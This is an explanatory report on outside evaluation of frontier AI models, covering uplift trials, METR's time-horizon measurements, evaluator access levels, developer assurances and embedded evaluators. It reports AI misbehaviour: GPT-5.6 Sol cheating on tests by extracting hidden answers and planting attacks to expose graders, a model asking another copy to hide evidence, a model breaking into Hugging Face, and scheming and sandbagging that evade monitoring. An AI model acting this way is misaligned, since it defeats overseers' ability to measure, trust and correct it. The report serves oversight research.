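The trial also revealed errors by specialists. The laboratory work was harder for beginners than the experts consulted beforehand had suggested, except for cell culture, which was easier. The models in the trial included o3, which had already outscored human virologists on written troubleshooting questions. Those scores had apparently led people to expect more from the models than beginners could get from them. The models frequently recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and Hong and colleagues suggest that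 beginners may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Weak elicitation might also explain this result. The AI group had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of its members never uploaded a photograph to a model. But those who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, so extra practice might not have helped much. Clumsy use of the models is arguably part of what a trial of novices should measure, though real novices will become less clumsy as they get used to AI.

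By December 2026, the null result was nearly a year and a half out of date. Participants had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks, and the trial included no later models. GPT-6.2 Astra's high score on SecureBio's virology test doesn't show how a new trial would turn out, because the 2025 models had also beaten the experts and still did not help the novices much. Someone would have to run the trial again, and the first trial's results came out half a year after its last laboratory session.

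The trial also didn't cover skilled biologists, people working in teams, or software that connects a model to automated laboratory equipment. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or carry out the whole process. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers set up, was one of the trial's two funders with a seat on its advisory board. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

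### A sound conclusion from poor evidence

Null results can also come from asking people. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker one, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of the evidence was an internal survey about how people used the model. In May, METR published a review of this part of the report, for which Anthropic had also shared some unpublished material.

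METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR objected to the way the questions were framed. Its earlier research had also found that people give unreliable answers to surveys of this kind. METR identified a gap in the wider argument as well, which is that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it, and that might also be dangerous.

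Anthropic's summary had also counted one person as answering "no" to a question they had not answered. The mistake was small, but it treated missing data as reassuring evidence, and each answer matters in a small survey.

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the evidence in the report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. METR's own evaluations indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of those fields.

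The lack of public reports that a model can run an entire field of research is itself a null result, and it could miss a real ability. If a model could do this, somebody would probably notice and mention it once many people had used the model for a few months. But a company that had achieved this in private might keep quiet, and this evidence does not exist before a model's release, when decisions about safeguards are most urgent.

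METR's review is useful because it separates Anthropic's conclusion, which METR agreed with, from the argument for it, which METR found flawed. Anyone who read only that METR agreed might have assumed that Anthropic had proved its case. To find the flaws, METR mostly needed to know how to design a survey and interpret its results, and an outsider can have that knowledge of measurement. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly.

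### Is a success easier to interpret?

Failures therefore seem harder to interpret than successes. A model can fail a task for many reasons, but if it completes the task, it was evidently able to. Barnett and Thiergart say that a success conclusively sets a lower limit on what the model can do. If outsiders could at least take successes at face value, they would need no expertise to recognise an alarming result.

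The Bayes example assumes that an incapable model never passes, so a pass proves that the model is capable. Suppose that incapable models pass 10% of the time by cheating, and capable ones pass 40% of the time. Out of 100 models, 8 of the 20 capable ones pass, and so do 8 of the 80 incapable ones. A model that passes then has only a 50% chance of being capable. If reviewers catch nine-tenths of the cheating, that chance rises to 91%. How strongly a pass indicates capability therefore depends on how well someone has checked it.

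METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, is a case where checking was not enough. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, judged by how long it takes a human expert, that the model completes half the time. To calculate it, METR gives the model software tasks of many different lengths and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

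Here t is the time an expert needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and b determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half. If a model completes nearly every task, there are very few failures from which to estimate h, so the estimate is extremely uncertain.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same basic harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. It also hid attacks in preliminary submissions that exposed the tests METR would use to mark its work. METR looks for cheating with keyword searches, language models and manual checks, and several people then review the suspicious runs.

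| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The top of the last interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting the cheating as failure probably underestimates the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Counting it as success treats stealing the answer to a long programming problem as equivalent to solving it, and gives a figure far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving out the runs with cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can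 affect how much a model cheats, so another evaluator might have obtained different numbers.

Nobody disputes what the model did, and the argument over how to count was about what the score meant. Some of the same behaviour might even have earned full marks in a hacking test, because such tests measure skills like breaking into a hidden file. In that narrow sense Barnett and Thiergart are right, and the records establish that GPT-5.6 Sol can find and exploit weaknesses in a test environment, but not that it can complete research that would take a person weeks.

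After its own measurement failed, METR still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research and that it fell below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that improves itself. METR based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared with it, so it relied partly on the developer's measurements. OpenAI also had to approve METR's account before publication.

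Even genuine successes on a test can mislead people about what a model does outside it. The virology scores before Hong and colleagues' trial are one example. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives another, reporting that OpenAI's models do worse on the real jobs its employees give them than on METR's original tasks. The writer and investor Ramez Naam used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate the length of real task that models complete 80% of the time. His estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google, while extrapolations from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as high, respectively. These comparisons are rough because real jobs lack the clear instructions and automatic marking of METR's tasks, but that difference is also one reason the scores can mislead.

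### Longer tasks and human graders

METR had known for some time that AI models were becoming too capable for its tasks. In January 2026 it expanded the collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 of these would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). In March, METR (2026) warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one mistake in its statistical model had lowered the estimates for recent AI models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. From May, METR's results page carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

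Outsiders have been able to examine some of these weaknesses because METR publishes its raw data and analysis code. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian recalculated the time horizons of 26 models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Fithian found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase.

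The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, looked at the human times instead. METR had treated these as exact, although some came from very few people and others were estimates. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. A consistent error in the human times, about as large as the differences between people, could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The speed at which horizons doubled changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. So METR's data provide better evidence about how fast models are improving than about what any one model can do, but capability thresholds apply to individual models. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which might affect the doubling time, and asked METR for the data.

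In November 2026 METR reported results on newer tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some of these tasks would take people far longer than those in the older collection, which raises the limit on what the test can measure. According to Faisal, recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

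Other new tasks have no answer that a computer can check. The older collection largely left out such tasks. In one, models designed an AI evaluation that METR could use in its research, and METR's staff marked the designs. In another, models graded philosophical arguments. The models did worse than people at the grading, and METR's employees did not consider any of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5 was graded "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

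These changes fix some problems but create others. METR cannot easily pay experts to spend weeks on each task, so most of the human times in the new collection are estimates, and ErnestScribbler's analysis suggests how much that could matter. There are also too few judgment tasks to predict how quickly models will improve at them. A human marker is probably harder to cheat than an automatic one, since there is no hidden file containing the answer. But anyone can check whether a program runs, while only someone who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one can check whether METR's staff were right to reject the models' designs.

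## What must outside evaluators take from the developer, and what can they check?

An outside evaluator can write its own tasks, hire virologists and publish its data, but it cannot make its own copy of a closed model. Developers decide how much access outsiders get, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Evaluators also need several things besides the model, each to prevent a different mistake.

| What the developer supplies | Likely mistake without it | Can the evaluator verify it? |
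|---|---|---|
| The same model that customers will use | Testing a weaker or older version | Only roughly, by repeating the tests after release |
| A version that refuses less | Taking refusals for inability | Partly, by comparing it with the normal version |
| The raw chain of thought | Missing signs that the model held back or noticed the test | Not whether training taught the model to hide its reasoning |
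| Setup instructions | Using the model badly and underestimating it | Whether they help, but not whether they are complete |
| Facts about training | Trusting results that training has distorted | Hardly ever |
| Time | Finding only the obvious dangers | Yes |
| Permission to publish | Leaving the public with a one-sided record | The evaluator can, but readers can't |

Evaluators can't always be sure which model they are testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that some providers switch to a weaker or compressed version when their servers are busy, without telling anyone. Others update the model during an evaluation, which invalidates the earlier results. If scores drop on the third day of testing, the provider may have changed the version it is serving.

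SecureBio's tests of GPT-5 show why an evaluator needs both the normal version of a model and one that refuses less. According to OpenAI's system card, the normal version refused every prompt in SecureBio's long biology tasks, so only the other version could show what the model could do. But on short questions about human pathogens, where refusals were rare or absent, the version that refused less scored 42.9% and the normal one 53.7%. An evaluator with only the version that refused less would have underestimated the model's knowledge by about 11 points. The two versions dated from different weeks in July 2025, so the difference in refusals may not explain the whole gap.

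The chain of thought helps evaluators look for sandbagging, when a model deliberately does worse than it could. METR used another AI model to review 789 of GPT-5's test runs and found no clear evidence of it. Its staff also read some of the reasoning and saw that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested, and once identified the exact METR task. This evidence is reassuring only if OpenAI had not trained the model to keep such thoughts out of its written reasoning, and METR had to ask OpenAI whether it had.

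Evaluators can check some of the developer's advice. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it tried OpenAI's Codex harness as well as its own. The model's estimated time horizon was under an hour in Codex and 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's harness, though the task sets were not identical. An evaluator that used only Codex would have reported a much shorter time horizon.

### How much access is enough?

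*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have to evaluate it.

Evaluators can have black-box, grey-box or white-box access to the model. With black-box access, they send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next word, and lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. With white-box access, they can examine and alter all the model's internal signals and decide what the model is rewarded for in further training.

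Access to a model's word probabilities reduces the role of luck in a test. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a dangerous multiple-choice question 2% of the time. An evaluator who asks 60 times has a 30% chance of never seeing the correct answer (0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30), but one who can see the probabilities can read off the 2% after asking once. Probabilities help much less with a long hacking task, because a model can complete it in countless ways.

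White-box methods have uncovered harmful behaviour in public models that black-box testing missed. Charnock and colleagues reported in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had tried these methods on a closed model.

Developers can share information about the training data, how they will deploy the model, their own test results, and their safeguards. If evaluators know the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), they can tell whether the model failed to answer a question because of an instruction or because it lacked the information. If they know how much of the training data concerned pathogens, they can guess which abilities to look for.

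More of one kind of access does not make up for a lack of another. If someone has trained a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, that phrase is very hard to find from outputs alone, even for an evaluator who has the whole training set. Extensive documents are of little use to a team that has only a week to read them and run its tests.

Charnock and colleagues group these kinds of access into three levels.

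| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including the chain of thought, versions that refuse less, and the option to switch off safety filters | System prompt, topics in the training data, details of safeguards, and assertions about the developer's own tests | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | Also grey-box, including word probabilities and further training | Also the settings used in deployment and a detailed account of the developer's test methods | At least 20 working days |
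| AL3 | Also white-box | Also the detailed contents of the training data, and full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 working days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates or low-risk models, AL2 for models much more capable than their predecessors, and AL3 when a release depends on the results. They consider AL2 clearly achievable for companies.

Several prominent evaluations had less time than AL1 requires. Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's work on GPT-5 took three weeks, or about 15 working days. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests, build a suitable harness or rerun tests that went wrong. But if the evaluation runs longer, the developer may keep changing the model, and the version tested may be rather different from the one customers get.

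Testing before release can come too late, even when evaluators get more time. METR pointed out that if it had found serious risks in GPT-5, the best time to act on them would already have passed. The risks it was studying can arise as soon as a company uses a model internally or someone steals the weights.

People already use the three labels differently. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, uses the same levels but puts the raw chain of thought and the system prompt in AL2, while Charnock and colleagues put both in AL1. A developer that shared both could therefore claim a higher level by citing the RUSI report, so a list of what the evaluators received is more informative than a label.

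### What Europe's code asks for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Companies that sign it agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Under the code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most serious risks and testing methods.

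The code is less definite about the rest. According to Charnock and colleagues, access can be appropriate by one of three standards, "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative, which they match to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. The match is their interpretation, and they acknowledge that others may read the code differently. Best practice means what model providers generally accept as the best way to assess and reduce the risks. Companies' habits therefore help set the minimum, and if they all gave evaluators very little access, it would be harder to argue that one company should give more. Charnock and colleagues add that following best practice may not be enough to comply.

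The code also lets a company do without outside evaluators if it has made reasonable efforts to find qualified ones and failed, or if it has shown that its model is as safe as one that has already been assessed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises both exemptions, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets conditions for the second. The new model's scores on relevant quick tests must not exceed the older model's by more than a negligible margin. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no difference between the models that would materially increase the risk. The company runs these tests itself, so if it fails to bring out the new model's abilities, it may wrongly conclude that the model needs no outside evaluation.

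Evaluators must not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and must be free to reach their own conclusions. This definition does not specify how much money would make an evaluator financially dependent. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers all its outside assessors payment or free use of its models, never on condition of a particular result, and that some assessors decline.

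### Assurances about GPT-5

When evaluators need facts that they cannot establish themselves, they can ask the developer to confirm them. For its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, METR listed the assumptions its conclusions depended on in what it called an assurance checklist, and asked OpenAI to confirm them. OpenAI's system card summarises some of the answers.

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI asserted | Could METR test it? |
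|---|---|---|
| Training had not made the results misleading | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning | No |
| The model was not suddenly much better at holding back or at sabotaging research | The abilities METR had measured fitted the increase in computing power used for training, and the reasoning was probably no harder to monitor than METR would assume | Partly, from the trend in its own results |
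| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted them, and of no technique or internal tool that would drastically improve performance | No |

METR could have looked for a better technique itself, but it could not find out what everyone at OpenAI knew. OpenAI's answers still made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). The system card adds that, with this background information, METR was much more confident in its conclusions than in earlier pre-release evaluations.

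Whether an assurance should have this effect depends on how likely the company would be to notice and admit a problem if there were one. Suppose METR had thought there was a 10% chance that training had distorted its results. If OpenAI would have noticed and admitted such a problem four times out of five, a reassuring answer lowers the chance to about 2%. If it would have done so only one time in five, the chance is still about 8%. METR has worked with OpenAI for years and can form a view about how likely OpenAI would be to do so, but most readers would have to guess.

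A developer's answer can be false because the person giving it doesn't know what another team did during training, or because the company is lying, as Audi did to California regulators. Those regulators could at least buy an Audi and test it.

The checklist is still better than unspoken trust because it shows readers which parts of the argument depend on the company's word. A specific false statement can also embarrass a company if an employee or a later investigation contradicts it. But the public has seen only a summary of the answers. Lucas Sato of METR said in an online comment that METR had redacted the checklist's exact wording and further details from its report, and that none of the redactions affected its conclusions.

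METR used the checklist again for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and added questions about what the model could do inside OpenAI. OpenAI answered that it did not rely on the model for critical safety work, and that humans provided some oversight whenever the model performed security-critical functions. METR stated that it had not independently verified any of the answers and assumed they were true. It also relied on confidential information from OpenAI to support its forecast about the company's models over the next six months, so readers could not examine that part of the argument.

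### The terms for GPT-5.6 Sol

By June 2026, OpenAI was giving METR more access and information. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it provided the final model, a version without the usual safeguards, the raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up the Codex harness. It also answered a questionnaire about the main claims in METR's risk assessment and told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company. In some, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

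That information is useful, and none of METR's tests would have produced it, but METR could not check whether it had heard about every incident. METR notes that a standard evaluation before release cannot establish whether models are simply learning to evade a company's monitoring, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems. This is one reason people have proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies.

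METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its account. The two organisations informally understood that these teams would look only for confidential material and would not judge METR's conclusions. METR reports that it made no changes to its conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result, and no other changes it considered problematic. It could freely publish anything that depended only on information that had since become public.

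But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk based on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, or as accountability the public could rely on METR to provide. It still considered the work an excellent step forward, and supported trying such arrangements without the extra friction of a formal oversight relationship.

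The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 show how broad such rights can be. OpenAI's confidential information includes unreleased models, their outputs, and the work an evaluator produces using the models. The evaluator must submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval. The terms of the agreement are also confidential, so an evaluator could not have explained these restrictions in detail if OpenAI had not published them. OpenAI says it reviews publications for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality, which is a broader review than the one METR described. A disagreement about accuracy could easily extend to the evaluator's conclusions.

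Nothing suggests that OpenAI has used these rights to suppress a damaging result, but outsiders probably wouldn't know if it had, because they see only the reports that the company approved. METR's statement that it changed no conclusions helps, but readers have to take that on trust too.

### Reviewing the method

Sometimes an outside organisation reviews how a developer ran its tests, without rerunning them. METR did this for gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI planned to publish. A company can't take published weights back, so OpenAI first tried to do what an attacker might do with them.

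*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this. The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. They then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialised biology questions, including laboratory procedures into which another model had inserted errors. They also trained it on capture-the-flag challenges to make it better at hacking. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

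After this training, gpt-oss did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and worse on the other three. OpenAI had rated o3 below its High threshold, so this result contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. On SecureBio's tests, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, a public Chinese model. Wallace and colleagues had not given the rival public models the same training, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already get.

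OpenAI explains that it asked for reviews of its method because few organisations outside the major developers have the infrastructure and expertise for such training. This is reasonable, since an outside team with a small budget might have made the model only a little more dangerous and drawn a falsely reassuring conclusion. But the evidence about the worst case still came from the company that wanted to release the model.

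OpenAI gave METR an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, another OpenAI model that had been through the same kind of training. METR could recommend additional tests or better ways to bring out dangerous abilities. Its suggestions had to be relevant to catastrophic risk and feasible for OpenAI to carry out within 14 working days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model's abilities overall or consider whether OpenAI should publish the weights. It also wasn't asked about attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology company that retrained the model at great expense and then published the result.

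METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine, but METR's table adds up to eight, with one of the urgent recommendations only partly met.

| Type of recommendation | Made | Adopted, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing out dangerous abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

The review improved the work. At METR's suggestion, OpenAI trained the model on material more like ProtocolQA, the test that seemed to matter most to the rating. OpenAI also reported results for a version trained only to stop refusing, which helped readers tell whether the model was refusing a task or was unable to do it.

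OpenAI only partly met one of METR's urgent requests, which was for clear criteria for rating a model High, because it did not share its internal thresholds. METR originally mentioned differences between the early draft and the published paper when it discussed this request. OpenAI asked METR to remove the passage because drafts are confidential, and METR did so. METR says its conclusions did not change, but readers lost a detail about the point on which METR was least satisfied.

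Methodology reviewers can find a badly designed experiment, but unless they rerun it, they have to assume that the developer has reported the results correctly and shown them a fair selection of transcripts. With gpt-oss, a well-funded outsider could repeat the training after release because the weights are public, but no outsider can do that with a closed model unless the developer allows it.

### What a report leaves out

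Most people never see the materials that METR saw and have only the developer's published report. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what a report should contain for outsiders to judge a test of chemical or biological knowledge. After consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and non-profits, they drew up a six-part checklist: the threat, the test and its grading, elicitation, the model's scores, the scores they are compared with, and the interpretation. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer should show it to an independent third party and include that party's statement in the report.

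*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed reports of spring 2025. Of the 23 criteria counted, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and the remaining seven were met by none. No report gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion.

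Individual tests often scored lower than that. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA. Gemini's report scored no higher than 5 of 19 for any test.

Such omissions can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI's report gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on an easier form of SecureBio's virology test, in which the model picks one correct answer. In the form SecureBio recommends, the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI had not ignored it. But a reader who didn't know about the difference between the forms could conclude from the equal scores that OpenAI's models had stopped improving at virology, and not see that the easier form might have stopped distinguishing between them.

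Gemini's report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. For one of those tests, the experts had taken a harder version than the model had. Anyone with access to the published literature could have added these scores without Google's help.

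Applying the checklist takes judgment, and all three researchers had helped to write it. They sent draft assessments to the companies for comment. The reports they studied appeared before the checklist, and the researchers thought that reporting was generally becoming more detailed. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a newer scheme that combines such reports with data from the test runs and descriptions of the tests, and presents this information differently to different kinds of reader.

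STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, so a company could meet every criterion while describing a poor test. A microbiologist or statistician with no connection to the company could then recognise from the report that the test was poor. The criteria do not help readers detect false statements, which they can do only if someone else has seen the evidence.

### Why developers hold back

Developers have reasons to limit access besides avoiding criticism. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, including some from the developers, for a report supported by Google. They identify risks such as model theft, tampering, accidental leaks, stolen passwords, and access that continues after the evaluation ends. Spies or criminals might find it easier to break into a small non-profit than into a large technology company.

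Evaluators can also learn trade secrets without stealing anything. A language model calculates the probability of each possible next word from an internal list of numbers. With enough of those probabilities, an outsider can work out how long the list is, which reveals something about the model's size and design. Evaluators who work with several companies may carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. A malicious evaluator with access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests could use it to carry out a real cyberattack.

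Extra access also takes up staff time. Someone has to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise the work, often just before a release, when the relevant people are busiest. Charnock and colleagues suggest two inexpensive measures: standard terms, so that companies need not negotiate each evaluation from scratch, and a staff member to coordinate evaluations.

Security is a strong reason not to send a copy of the weights to an outside office, but it does not justify giving evaluators of a major model a week instead of a month. It is also a weak reason not to tell them whether training rewarded the model for hiding its reasoning, since a yes or no reveals little that a competitor could use, although nobody outside the developer can check the answer.

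Several proposals would give evaluators deeper access without handing over the model. The simplest is an interface that lets them examine internal signals or train the model further while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Evaluators can also work at the company's offices, using accounts that expire automatically and log all activity, or read sensitive documents in a supervised room. Regulators and auditors in other industries already use similar methods.

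More ambitious schemes rely on special hardware or mathematics. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. A developer could put its model inside, an evaluator could add its test questions, and only the agreed results would come out. This would also protect the evaluator, since a developer that saw the questions could train a model on them. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the data used in it. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that a particular model had produced a particular set of answers, which would let the evaluator detect a secretly substituted version.

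Neither technique was ready for routine use on the largest models when Charnock and colleagues assessed them. The calculations were too slow at that scale, and secure enclaves still required all parties to be online at once.

Even if engineers solve those problems, the techniques can verify only facts about data and calculations. They could help confirm which model an evaluator tested, and perhaps some facts about its training data, but they could not confirm that nobody at OpenAI knew of evidence against METR's results. Confirming that depends on what employees have seen and are willing to say.

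## Does placing evaluators inside the company close the gap?

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company with access close to an employee's, and who can at least ask the employees what they have seen. The idea caught on among developers in September 2026, after OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face that summer. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a wave of such incidents.

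That month Amodei proposed in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the central passage. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan whatever its competitors did.

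*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September. Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also spoke in favor of embedding evaluators. Separately, companies that signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). That pledge is looser than Altman's.

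### What each company arranged

On 18 September, Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. On 15 October, Anthropic said it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

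OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four partners. Apollo Research and METR had already tested OpenAI's models. Transluce studies how AI systems behave, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings.

| Company and evaluator | Team and time | Task and access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people, from October | Risk assessments, using nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team |
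| Anthropic and Accenture | Led by Faculty, with investment planned over five years | Testing models and safeguards, and checking whether models pursue the goals Anthropic intends |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people, four months | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, using selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| OpenAI and METR | Two assessments | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), then a test of its monitoring |
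| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks on site | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | A team of interpretability researchers | The internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in the press article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that METR's six evaluators at Anthropic have company hardware and desks. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower arrangement, in which Transluce reviews the tests OpenAI runs on its models late in training and provides conclusions to both the company and the public.

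The funding differs even more than the access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, though it accepted free tokens and used most of them to analyse data. By contrast, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building up this kind of evaluation.

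*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. This is a change from the older terms, under which Anthropic could have blocked all of METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it redacted nothing. Under the new terms, Anthropic can still remove any non-public information, but METR can tell readers that Anthropic has done so and whether the findings depend heavily on what is missing.

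Apollo has a similar arrangement with OpenAI and will publish two reports. Under the terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential.

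One of Apollo's terms weakens the main advantage of being inside the company. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes. But if someone at OpenAI spoke up as the Volkswagen employee did, Apollo would have a good idea of where to look but could not publish what it heard without that confirmation or independent evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can at least say so and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

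### Looking at the training as well as the model

Apollo Research had argued for embedding before it signed any agreement. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why tests of a finished model are not enough. First, some of the worst harm could happen while the company is using a model internally, long before release. Second, much of the risk depends on the company's practices, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model and how staff respond to alarms. Third, a finished model may detect that it is being tested. The Hugging Face break-in illustrates the first two reasons. It happened during development, so no test of a final version could have caught it, and nobody at OpenAI was monitoring the model.

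Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) gives a fuller version of the argument. It concerns scheming, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides this from them. To escape detection, a scheming model must be good enough at choosing when to misbehave that it does nothing obviously wrong while people are watching. Its reasoning must also be too obscure for anyone to work out how it would act in other circumstances.

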